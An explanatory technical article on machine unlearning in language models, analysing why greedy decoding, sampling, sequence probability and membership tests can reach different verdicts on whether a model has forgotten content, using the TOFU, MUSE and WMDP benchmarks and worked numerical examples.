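# Why probability, membership and greedy-decoding tests disagree about whether an unlearned language model has forgotten

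## Text, probability and decoding in an unlearned model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer carries chosen parts of its training data. There are legal and safety reasons to do this for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people demand the deletion of their data, authors have sued over copyrighted text, and governments worry that models could help someone build a weapon. The surest method is to delete the material and train again from scratch, but this is so expensive that developers look for cheaper ways to edit the finished model. These edits rarely come with a guarantee, so someone has to check whether they worked. Most checks use one of three kinds of test. The first looks at what the model writes when it always picks its most likely next word, the second measures the probability it gives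 to the text it was meant to forget, and the third checks whether it still behaves like a model trained on that text. These tests often disagree about the same model.

### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. To write a sentence, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The rule for picking is called the decoding scheme. Whoever runs the model chooses this rule, and the same weights (the numbers learned in training) can produce quite different text under different rules.

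Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget that an invented author was born in Porto. After the prompt "The author was born in", only four tokens have a non-negligible probability. The table gives the chance of each under several schemes.

| Decoding scheme | Lisbon | Porto | Madrid | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
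| Temperature 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output, here Lisbon. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Ten independent draws from the plain distribution would include Porto at least once with probability 1 − 0.68¹⁰, or about 98%.

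Temperature sampling divides the logits by a chosen number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the four probabilities before rescaling, which widens Lisbon's lead, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which narrows it. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

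The conversion from logits gives even absurd tokens a small probability, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) links this tail to the incoherent text that plain sampling can produce. Top-k and top-p address this by limiting sampling to the more likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. It keeps three cities when p is 0.9, but only Lisbon when p is 0.4, because Lisbon's probability is already 0.48. Sampling then gives the same result as greedy decoding, so reported results from sampling with a low p deserve a closer look.

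The choice of decoding scheme matters more when testers and users choose differently. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed systems widely use sampling, while the common unlearning benchmarks rely almost entirely on greedy decoding.

It is also possible to measure how likely a known text is without letting the model write anything. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the known text and, at each position, reads off the probability of the true next token given the true preceding ones, whatever the model would have written there. Multiplying these numbers gives the sequence probability of an answer a = a₁ … aₙ to a question q:

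P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Suppose the true answer is "Porto in 1961" and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.32, 0.90 and 0.95. The sequence probability is their product, about 0.27. Greedy decoding would pick "Lisbon" as the first token and never continue from "Porto", but teacher forcing still scores the two tokens that follow it.

Such products shrink quickly with length. A passage of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of about 0.005, which looks negligible even though the model predicts every token well. Many researchers therefore report the length-normalised probability, P(a | q) raised to the power 1/n, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.9 for the long passage and about 0.65 for the short answer. The raw and normalised probabilities are both correct, but they can give very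 different impressions of the same model.

### What unlearning changes

Researchers usually divide the training data into a forget set, which holds the texts or facts that unlearning is meant to remove, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The original model is trained on both sets, and the retrained model is trained in the same way on the retain set alone. In the classical definition, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned model behaves just like the retrained model.

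This standard is hard to apply to large language models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that full retraining is generally infeasible at their scale and that outside auditors have no access to proprietary training data. They therefore restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else. This goal can differ from matching a retrained model. A model that never read about the author might still give Porto some probability, perhaps because the surname looks Portuguese. To match it, an unlearned model should keep that probability, and reducing it to zero overshoots.

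Three methods of unlearning recur in the experiments.

- **Gradient ascent and GradDiff.** Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of its training text, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, combines this with ordinary training on the retain set, so that the forget text loses probability while the retain text keeps it.
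- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** NPO also lowers the probability of the forget set, but the push on each text fades as its probability falls relative to what the original model gave it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed it because plain gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength on text already unlearned, until the model writes gibberish.
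- **Representation misdirection (RMU).** RMU works on the hidden activations, the lists of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. It steers the activations for forget text at one layer towards a random direction and, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets out, penalises drift from the original activations on retain text.

GradDiff and NPO act directly on the output probabilities that a probability test measures, whereas RMU affects them only indirectly, by disturbing activations in an earlier layer.

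### Three benchmarks

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), is the most controlled of the benchmarks. It has 200 fictional authors, generated with GPT-4, and 20 questions and answers about each. The model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors while remembering the others. Since the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them in finetuning, a short round of further training on top of a general model. Making a retrained model therefore takes little compute. The researchers finetune one copy of the general model on all 200 authors and another, the retrained model, on only those to be kept.

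In their baseline figures, finetuning raised the score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The model scored 0.36 before it was trained on anything about these authors, so an overlap score above zero does not prove that a model remembers the answer. Much of the 0.36 presumably comes from answers that repeat the wording of the question.

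MUSE (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with one version built from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and another from the Harry Potter novels. In the news version, the model must forget about 0.8 million tokens of articles and keep other articles of the same kind. In the book version, it must forget the novels but keep the contents of a fan wiki about them. The tests check for the wording by having the model continue a passage, and for the content by asking it questions. MUSE also has retrained models, because the researchers started with models that had not seen the articles or the novels and finetuned them as in TOFU.

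*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous material or a component of it, because a public list of the dangerous material would itself help attackers. The forget set consists of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which stand in for a whole field of knowledge. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so the model does not have to write anything. Blind guessing scores 25%.

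WMDP does not include a retrained model for comparison. Unlearning starts from an off-the-shelf model that learned its biology from a vast pretraining corpus, so a proper comparison would require filtering that corpus and repeating the pretraining. The target is instead accuracy near 25%. This is a weaker standard than it looks, because a model that never read the hazardous papers could still use general biology to rule out some wrong options.

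### What "recoverable" can mean

To call forgotten content recoverable is to say something about the person trying to recover it, and four levels of access matter here.

Information may be recoverable in the sense that a person can get it with one ordinary query. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes the usual test for this, which gives the model the opening of a training text, decodes greedily and counts a success only if the continuation matches the original exactly. In the example above, Porto is not recoverable in this sense.

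*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) considers a regular user who can query the model n times. Ten tries would almost always be enough to produce Porto at least once, but the user would still have to recognise it as the right answer, and Lisbon would probably appear more often. This matters a good deal for a short fact but hardly at all for a long verbatim passage, because nobody produces a page of a novel by accident.

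Some commercial services return logits along with the text, and Li and colleagues assume their attacker can see them. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can read them too. With this access, a tester can measure how likely a text is even when its probability is far too small for it to appear in any realistic number of samples. But teacher forcing scores a text that the tester already has, so it is better suited to confirming that a model knows a given passage than to discovering what the passage was.

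A person who can alter the weights has the most power. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) includes two such interventions among its stress tests: relearning, which trains the unlearned model a little further, and quantisation, which stores its weights at lower numerical precision. Quantisation adds no information, so if forgotten content returns after it, the unlearned model still contained that content. Relearning on the forget set is harder to interpret because it trains the model on the text again. *OpenUnlearning* therefore compares how fast the unlearned model relearns the text with how fast a model that never saw the text learns it.

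### One model, different verdicts

Lee and colleagues unlearned the news articles using NPO and ordinary training on the retain set, then measured the result in several ways. When they gave the unlearned model the openings of these articles, the overlap between its continuations and the real ones was 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. The original model scored 58.4, and the retrained model, which had never seen the articles, scored 20.8. By this measure, the unlearned model has forgotten the articles, and its continuations match them even less than the retrained model's do.

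However, the unlearned model scored 54.6 on questions about the same articles, much closer to the original model's 63.9 than to the retrained model's 33.1. It also failed the privacy test, which measures how well an outsider can separate forgotten articles from unseen ones and compares the result with the retrained model's. The ideal score is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept anything within five points of it, but this model scored 105.8. The positive sign indicates over-suppression, meaning that the forgotten articles had become so improbable that an outsider could identify them by their low probability. Because of the same suppression, the model would probably have passed a test that counts low probability as success.

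Reisizadeh and colleagues asked another model unlearned with NPO a question from the same news benchmark, about the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666. Under greedy decoding, the model produced an irrelevant line about debris, but at least one of 64 sampled answers contained the correct number, 669. This does not necessarily show a leak, because 669 is not hard to guess from 666, and the retrained model also produced it within 64 samples.

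These measurements can all be correct. The same model can fail to copy an article, state a fact from it after enough attempts, and assign the article a probability that no retrained model would. The verdict on whether the model has forgotten the article therefore depends on which of these the tester measures.

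## How one model can pass one test and fail another

All three kinds of test depend on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of the forgotten text, but each requires something different of those probabilities. Greedy decoding reproduces the text only if the true token ranks first at every position, however small its lead. Sampling can reproduce the text even when some true tokens rank second, provided the product of the tokens' probabilities is large enough for the number of attempts someone will make. A membership test requires only a detectable difference from the probability that a model retrained without the text would give.

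A text can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Three invented cases

In Case A, a model is supposed to have forgotten a five-token answer. After unlearning, it gives the correct first token a probability of 0.30 and a rival token 0.45. If the correct first token is chosen, the model gives each of the other four a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the rival and produces a different answer, so the original answer counts as forgotten under a greedy-decoding test. But the sequence probability of the original answer is 0.30 × 0.9⁴, or 0.197, so eleven samples have a 90% chance of including it. A retrained model might give the first token 0.02 and the others 0.6 each. Its sequence probability would be 0.0026, and it would need 888 samples for the same 90% chance.

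The true answer in this case may even be the most likely one, since picking the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely whole answer. Suppose the answer that starts with the rival token continues with four tokens, each with probability 0.6. Its sequence probability is then 0.058, less than a third of the true answer's.

Case B concerns a passage of fifty tokens. The unlearned model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.5 each, which makes each the most likely choice at its position. It gives the remaining token 0.3, behind a rival at 0.6, so greedy decoding copies the passage up to that token and then diverges. The probability of the whole sequence is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so sampling would take about two quadrillion attempts on average to produce it. A retrained model that gives every token 0.4 has a sequence probability of about 10⁻²⁰, which makes the passage some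 42,000 times likelier under the unlearned model. A membership test can use this difference even though neither greedy decoding nor a practical amount of sampling would reproduce the full passage.

Case C changes only the odd token's probability, which is now 0.5 like the rest, and the token now ranks first. Greedy decoding therefore reproduces the whole passage every time, but sampling at temperature 1 almost never does, because the sequence probability has less than doubled.

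The table sets the cases side by side. All the numbers are invented.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Token probabilities | 0.30 once, 0.9 four times | 0.5 at 49 positions, 0.3 at one | 0.5 throughout |
| True token ranks first | 4 of 5 positions | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Greedy decoding writes the text | No | No | Yes |
| Sequence probability | 0.197 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
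| Samples for a 90% chance | 11 | about 4 quadrillion | about 3 quadrillion |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Retrained model's sequence probability | 0.0026 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Times likelier than under the retrained model | 76 | 42,000 | 70,000 |

Longer passages are harder to sample because their sequence probabilities are smaller, but they can be easier to detect with a membership test. If the unlearned model is slightly more confident than the retrained one at each token, the per-token probability ratios multiply. In Case B, the length-normalised probabilities are 0.49 and 0.40, and over fifty tokens this difference grows into the factor of 42,000. Such a factor is evidence of training on the passage only if the two models differ by less on text that neither has seen.

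Greedy decoding can find text that sampling misses when sampling is limited to a few attempts. Case C is an example, and real models behave in a similar way. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* compares the two tests on 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, an open model. When a text counted as extractable only if sampling was 99.9% certain to produce it, sampling needed more than 169 attempts per text to approach the share that greedy decoding found with one.

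The sampling figures also depend on the temperature. Suppose that wherever the true token has probability 0.5, two other tokens have 0.25 each. At a temperature of 0.2, the true token's share rises to 0.94, and a single sample reproduces the passage in Case C about 5% of the time. In Case B the chance rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about one in 640, even though the lower temperature makes the one demoted token much less likely. A temperature of zero is greedy decoding, which never produces the passage in Case B. For long texts, then, the choice of temperature can matter far more than the number of samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew their 64 answers to the bus-route question at a temperature of 0.2, so those answers are weak evidence of what the same model would write at temperature 1.

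A tester can also use teacher forcing to count the positions at which the true token ranks first. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses this measure, called Exact Memorization. It gives 80% in Case A and 98% in Case B, although greedy decoding fails on both. But the count does not show which tokens the model still predicts. In the paper's simplified example, the answer states that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After unlearning, the model still predicts six of the nine tokens, but it misses "florist", "game" and "developer", the words that give the parents' jobs. In Case A, by contrast, the model misses only the first token, and the answer is easy to sample.

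### One token in a real passage

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* also gives a real example that closely resembles Case A. The model is Pythia 12B, a larger relative of the one above, and it had not undergone any unlearning. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. The true token ranked first for the first 36 of these, so greedy decoding copied the text exactly. The 37th true token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and its output no longer matched the original.

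If the model had been given the true token at that point, greedy decoding would have completed the passage, because every later token ranked first. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1 sometimes picks the second-ranked token, and it produced the full passage with a probability of 16.2%. At that rate, generating the passage takes about six attempts on average, and fourteen attempts are enough for a 90% chance. The typical token had a probability of around 0.96 under this scheme, so the model had memorised the passage very well, but the standard greedy test would still record the passage as not extractable.

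The greedy output was still a close copy, with an edit distance from the original of only 16%, measured in tokens. A test based on word overlap would probably have flagged it. But high overlap can also hide a factual error. Another passage in the same experiments is an encyclopaedia entry about a Japanese handball player who competed at the 1988 Summer Olympics. The greedy output was even closer to the original, with an edit distance of 10%, but it put him at the 1984 Games, getting wrong one of the few facts in the entry. Sampling produced the correct text about 9% of the time.

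The researchers chose five such passages to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not indicate how common it is. They do establish that the mechanism does not require unlearning. Any model that is confident about a text except at one position can fail a greedy test and still produce the text after a few samples.

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in unlearned models. They plotted the next-token distribution as a model wrote an answer it should have forgotten. Greedy decoding avoids the first sensitive token, the digit "1". If sampling draws the "1", the distribution becomes sharply peaked, and the tokens that follow, "3" and "years", become far more likely. A developer who inspects only the greedy answer would miss this change, because greedy decoding never produces the "1".

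They also give numbers for a question about the cost of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, where the answer to be forgotten is £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the digit 4 an average probability of about 0.18. Later tokens had higher probabilities, with 0.64 for one and 0.86 for the final zero. The first digit therefore accounted for much of the answer's low probability, as in Case A.

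This example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only two of the 500 samples contained the correct price, so the averages rest on two outputs. Including only outputs that leaked also favours contexts where the rest of the answer was likely anyway. And any model trained on English prices would give a high probability to a zero after "£45.5". Showing that the article left a trace would require comparing these probabilities with those of the retrained model. The example does show how quickly an answer can become probable once its opening is in place, whatever the reason.

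### Why unlearning losses leave text behind

Most unlearning methods work in a way that makes such patterns likely. Gradient ascent uses the logarithm of the sequence probability as its loss, the quantity that training reduces. This is a sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, each given the true tokens before it, so training pushes them all down at once, though not equally. *CE-U* (2025) gives the gradient for a single position. The true token's logit falls in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The logit of a near-certain true token therefore hardly changes, and the most probable alternative's logit rises the most.

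Suppose the true first token of an answer has a probability of 0.60, its main rival has 0.25, and three other tokens have 0.05 each. Each of the next four answer tokens has 0.98, and its only rival has 0.02. If each update changes the logits by exactly the amounts in the formula, two updates are enough to put the first token's main rival ahead, 0.54 to 0.27. The four later tokens only fall to about 0.978. Greedy decoding no longer gives the answer, but the answer's sequence probability is still 0.25, compared with 0.55 before unlearning.

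Stopping training at this point would produce a model much like Case A. A developer might well stop here, since the model already passes a greedy test and further training could damage its other abilities. If training continues, the push on the first token grows as its probability falls. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the objective has no limit, so training can always increase the loss by making the target token less likely, either by lowering its logit or by raising others. The result is then over-suppression or gibberish.

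This affects some tokens more than others. *SHRED* (2026) observes that in a memorised text, names, dates and other informative tokens tend to have lower probabilities than the punctuation and stock phrases around them, even when the model is confident about everything. Under the 1 − p rule, they should therefore get the strongest push. The paper's method demotes only the informative tokens and trains the model to keep its original predictions at the other positions.

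The fading push of NPO is another reason for unlearning to stop early. If r is the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the original model, the loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as r falls. If β is 1 and the first token's probability drops to a tenth of its original value, the push on the entire answer falls to 18% of its starting strength, even if the other tokens have not moved at all. With β at 0.1 it would still be 89%, so the effect depends heavily on this setting. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) analyses the same reweighting and finds that NPO forgets less strongly than gradient ascent but preserves more of the model's other abilities.

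Training on the retain set also protects the later tokens. Once an answer has named a city, ordinary grammar often determines the words that follow, and the same grammar appears throughout the retain set. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines structural tokens as those whose suppression would force the model to do worse on the retain set. A method that combines the forget and retain objectives is therefore unlikely to suppress them.

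### Where the suppression falls

The best direct evidence on which tokens unlearning suppresses complicates this account. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned ten TOFU authors and studied the questions that ask for an author's full name. The answers begin with nearly identical wording, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", and end with the name. The researchers divided the average negative log-probability of the shared wording by that of the names. This ratio rose steadily during unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which means that all three methods suppressed the shared wording more than the names.

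This seems to contradict the 1 − p rule, since the model should be more certain of a stock opening than of a name. It probably happens because updates change weights that many texts share, whereas the example above treats each position separately. Each name appears in only a few answers, but the same opening recurs in many, so the small updates add up. Yoon and colleagues give a similar explanation and note that the questions also repeat each other's wording.

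The researchers then trained the unlearned model a little further on harmless data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions that asked for other authors' names brought the forgotten names back within a few updates, but training on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations did not. The name questions contained none of the forgotten names, so those names must still have been in the weights, and the model had learned to avoid the opening words that led to them. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, the suppression became more balanced and the names did not return.

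Suppressing common wording also harmed the model's recall of the authors it was supposed to remember. Its word-overlap score on those authors was only 0.10 after unlearning on the original forget set, compared with 0.41 after unlearning on a paraphrased version. This fits the claim in *Learning What to Forget* that suppressing structural tokens does a lot of damage to what a model should retain.

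Test results can depend on which tokens are suppressed. If only the first token of the name is suppressed, sampling can still reach the name by drawing that token. If ten words of introduction before the name are suppressed, the whole answer has a low sequence probability and sampling may not produce it, but the name could still be likely if a user types the introduction in the prompt. Two testers using teacher forcing can therefore reach different verdicts if one scores the whole answer and the other scores the name given its introduction.

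Unlearning can also lower the probabilities of many tokens at once. In a single case study, *CALIBURN* (2026) plots token probabilities for a response about Harry Potter before and after unlearning. NPO lowered them across all the tokens, while the paper's own method, which penalises confident tokens more heavily, had its largest effect on words such as "magical". A broad decline can produce Case C. If unlearning takes fifty tokens from 0.9 to 0.5 each, the sequence probability falls by a factor of nearly six trillion, but greedy decoding still recites the passage word for word.

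To make a text very unlikely to be sampled, a developer has to lower the true token's probability far enough at enough positions. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) builds a method on this idea. If the true token's probability is at most ρ at each of m positions, the sequence probability is at most ρᵐ. A cap of 0.3 at one position guarantees only that the text appears in no more than 30% of samples, while the same cap at ten positions limits it to about six in a million. This bound applies only to one exact wording, and it does not cover membership tests, which might detect the suppression itself.

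This arithmetic applies less well to RMU, because no term in its loss refers to a particular token. Shkabrii and colleagues explain that if all the forget text's activations reached the same random vector, the later layers would have nothing to distinguish the forgotten questions and would have to produce the same answer to all of them. If the activations move only part of the way to that vector, no simple rule predicts which tokens will stop being the most probable.

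*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues more generally that what a model reveals and what it stores depend on different components. The decoder, which turns internal representations into output, can become insensitive to a secret while earlier layers still encode it. This is a mathematical argument about what is possible. Methods that update every layer may also change the stored information, but a low output probability does not show how much of it they removed.

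### Lowered from the original, raised above the retrained model

Unlearning can have "reduced" the probability of a text that is still "elevated", because the two words use different baselines. Suppose the original model gave each of the five tokens in Case A a probability of 0.95. Its sequence probability was then 0.77, and unlearning has lowered it to about a quarter of that, which is still 76 times the retrained model's probability. The comparison with the original model measures how much unlearning changed the probability, while the comparison with the retrained model measures how much of the effect of training on the forget set is still visible.

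Further unlearning can push the answer's probability below the second baseline. If the first token's probability falls to 0.0001 and the others stay at 0.9, the sequence probability is about 0.00007, some forty times lower than under the retrained model. Greedy decoding doesn't produce the answer, and sampling needs around 35,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing it, so both tests count it as forgotten. A membership test could still detect the answer, this time because it is too improbable. The suppressed news articles in the previous section failed the privacy test for this reason.

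Even a probability that matches the retrained model's may describe only one wording of the answer. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment on six Llama-3.2-3B models that had gone through different sequences of earlier training. The researchers unlearned one phrasing of an unsafe reply in each model and tracked another phrasing with a similar meaning. In four models only the targeted phrasing lost probability, and in the other two both did. Similarly, when a fact is unlearned, the rival token that overtakes the true one could begin a paraphrase. Greedy decoding would then reveal the fact in new words, even though an exact-match test and the sequence probability of the original text both suggest that the model has forgotten it.

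## The view that content is recoverable if the model writes it out

People who use a chatbot see the text it writes, not the probability it assigns to a passage, so a passage it never writes does not reach them. On this view, a tester can check unlearning by asking the model for the content it was meant to forget and reading the answer. The tester does not need the weights or the probabilities, so an outsider can run the check through the same interface as any customer, as long as it allows a temperature of zero.

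Greedy decoding also makes the check repeatable, so nobody can improve a method's score by sampling again. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), greedy extraction is the most common way to measure memorisation, both in research and in technical reports for new models.

### Exact copies

Researchers call the usual greedy test for exact copying "discoverable extraction". In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the model a prefix of up to 450 tokens and required it to reproduce the suffix, the next 50 tokens (about 25 words). Other researchers have used 32 tokens for both the prefix and the suffix, as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* notes.

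The test takes little compute. Carlini and colleagues could check about 50,000 sequences in a few hours, whereas some rival definitions of memorisation would have required them to train hundreds of models.

Matching a long suffix is convincing because a model can often guess the next word of a sentence but is very unlikely to produce 25 particular words by chance. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to two models of similar size. GPT-Neo, which was trained on the texts, completed 40% of them exactly. GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages, completed about 6%, mostly runs of numbers, repeated tokens and common phrases. An exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation if the passage is distinctive, but not if it is boilerplate.

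Recitation is weaker evidence about where the model learned the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as training text too, because the model has seen its content. In unlearning, a famous paragraph from a novel may also appear in reviews that belong to the retain set. A model retrained on the retain set alone might therefore also recite the paragraph. If the unlearned model recites it, that shows the model can copy the novel, but not that the unlearning method failed.

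A failure to match proves much less than a match, because a model may complete a text only when given a longer prefix. The largest model that Carlini and colleagues studied in detail, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the texts in their evaluation set when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The set deliberately over-represented repeated texts, so these figures do not estimate how much of the whole training set is extractable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* predicts that longer prefixes will uncover memorisation that is already there, but will not make every suffix certain. An unlearned model could therefore pass a test with short prefixes and still reproduce the supposedly forgotten text when given a full page of context.

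The exact-match rule misses other copying. Some texts that appeared thousands of times in the training data did not count as matches, although the model completed many of them almost perfectly, with differences only in unimportant characters. Among texts repeated 100 times, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. A model that starts on one forgotten article and continues with another would pass a test that compares its output only with the first.

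Carlini and colleagues left out random sampling because they wanted to find as much memorised text as possible, and earlier work by McCoy and colleagues had found that sampled text contains more word sequences that are new to the model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), which studies attacks on unlearned models, gives a similar reason for using greedy decoding by default.

This argument is good for a single attempt at a text whose true tokens all rank first, as Case C shows. But Carlini and colleagues did not test sampling, so they did not measure what repeated attempts would find. They tested beam search, which keeps many partial continuations and looks for the likeliest complete one. With 100 beams, it extracted just under two percentage points more text on average, and at most 5.6 points more.

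That small gain suggests that the choice between greedy decoding and beam search matters little for ordinary models. It can matter more for unlearned models, because unlearning may have moved a true token from first place to second while leaving the rest of the answer intact, as in Case A. Greedy decoding is then a poor way to maximise extraction.

### Partial copies

An exact match is also too strict for short answers, which a model can phrase in many ways. TOFU and MUSE score the overlap of words instead, using a version of ROUGE called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this list has L words, the reference answer has r and the model's answer has m, then

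recall = L / r, precision = L / m, F1 = 2L / (r + m).

Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from TOFU. The reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in Historical Fiction", and the model answers that she "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". Both sentences begin with her name, so they share five words in order. The reference has seven words and the model's answer has nine, which gives a recall of 0.71, a precision of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.63. (The paper prints a score of 0.8. Recall would be 0.8 if the reference also contained the words "the genre of", so the table may have shortened it.)

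Recall and F1 can give the same answer very different scores. In the bus-route question from MUSE, the reference answer is "669". The original model answered with a 13-word sentence that contained the number, which gave a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.14. Reisizadeh and colleagues use recall for these questions, while the MUSE paper specifies F1, so their scores are not directly comparable with MUSE's.

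MUSE uses ROUGE-L for both of its text tests. The verbatim score is the average for continuations of passages, and the knowledge score is the average for answers to questions, both on a scale of 0 to 100. On the Harry Potter novels, the original model had a verbatim score of 99.8 and a knowledge score of 59.4, while the retrained model had 14.3 and 28.9.

The verbatim and knowledge scores can differ widely. Lee and colleagues tested a method called Who's Harry Potter, which trains a second copy of the model further on the novels and then lowers the probability of the tokens that this extra training made more likely. The unlearned model's verbatim score fell to 18.0, close to the retrained model's, but its knowledge score was still 55.7. It had mostly stopped reproducing the novels' text but could still answer questions about them. A tester who judges by generated text therefore has to decide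 whether "the content" means the wording or the facts.

A low score may also mean that the model can no longer write properly. Gradient ascent without training on the retain set reduced both scores to zero on the novels, but the model also scored zero on questions about the material it was supposed to keep. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) point out in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that quantisation can also damage a model's writing enough to lower its ROUGE score, whatever the model knows. Low overlap with the forgotten text is evidence of forgetting only if the model still answers other questions well.

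### How much help the model needs

Extraction Strength measures how much of an answer the tester has to supply before greedy decoding completes the rest exactly. If the answer has T tokens and the shortest sufficient prefix has k, the score is 1 − k/T. It is 1 if the question alone is enough and 0 if the model cannot get even the last token right.

*Learning What to Forget* points out that when unlearning lowers an answer's probability without changing which tokens rank first, Extraction Strength stays high, while probability-based measures would show progress.

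Exact Memorization is the share of tokens that match. Unlike Extraction Strength, it depends on how the tester obtains the model's tokens. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) uses teacher forcing, as Shkabrii and colleagues do. Dorna and colleagues instead define the measure on the model's response, and Lee, Kim and Jo likewise describe a position-by-position match. If the model writes that response freely, an early mistake can prevent every later token from matching.

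Extraction Strength avoids this problem because it requires a complete match. If every token the model writes is the true one, free writing and teacher forcing give it the same context.

Case B shows how far the scores can differ. The true token ranks first at 49 of 50 positions, and only the position of the exception varies in the table. The last column excludes chance matches after the model's output first departs from the true text.

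| Position of the token that ranks second | Extraction Strength | Exact Memorization, teacher forcing | Exact Memorization, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 25th | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 50th | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The sequence probability is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the model writes 49 of the 50 tokens without help, yet its Extraction Strength is zero because no prefix makes it produce the final token. *Learning What to Forget* warns that small deviations like this can distort the measure. It treats Extraction Strength as a lower bound on memorisation and supplements it with scores from a model that judges the answers.

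Free writing has another weakness when the tester matches tokens by position. Suppose the reference is "The author was born in Porto in 1961" and the model writes "The author was actually born in Porto in 1961". If each word is one token, only the first three of eight positions match, although the model has stated every fact. ROUGE-L recall, by contrast, would be 1.

With teacher forcing, Exact Memorization falls between a text test and a probability test. Like greedy decoding, it depends on which token ranks first, but it replaces each wrong token with the true one before the model predicts the next, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation. The size of the probabilities doesn't affect the score, so a true token that narrowly ranks first counts as much as one that is almost certain.

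The score also needs a sensible baseline. Shkabrii and colleagues calculate how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set, which is about 1% of the time on TOFU. A model that never saw the answer could easily beat this baseline, because it can predict many of the answer's words from the surrounding grammar.

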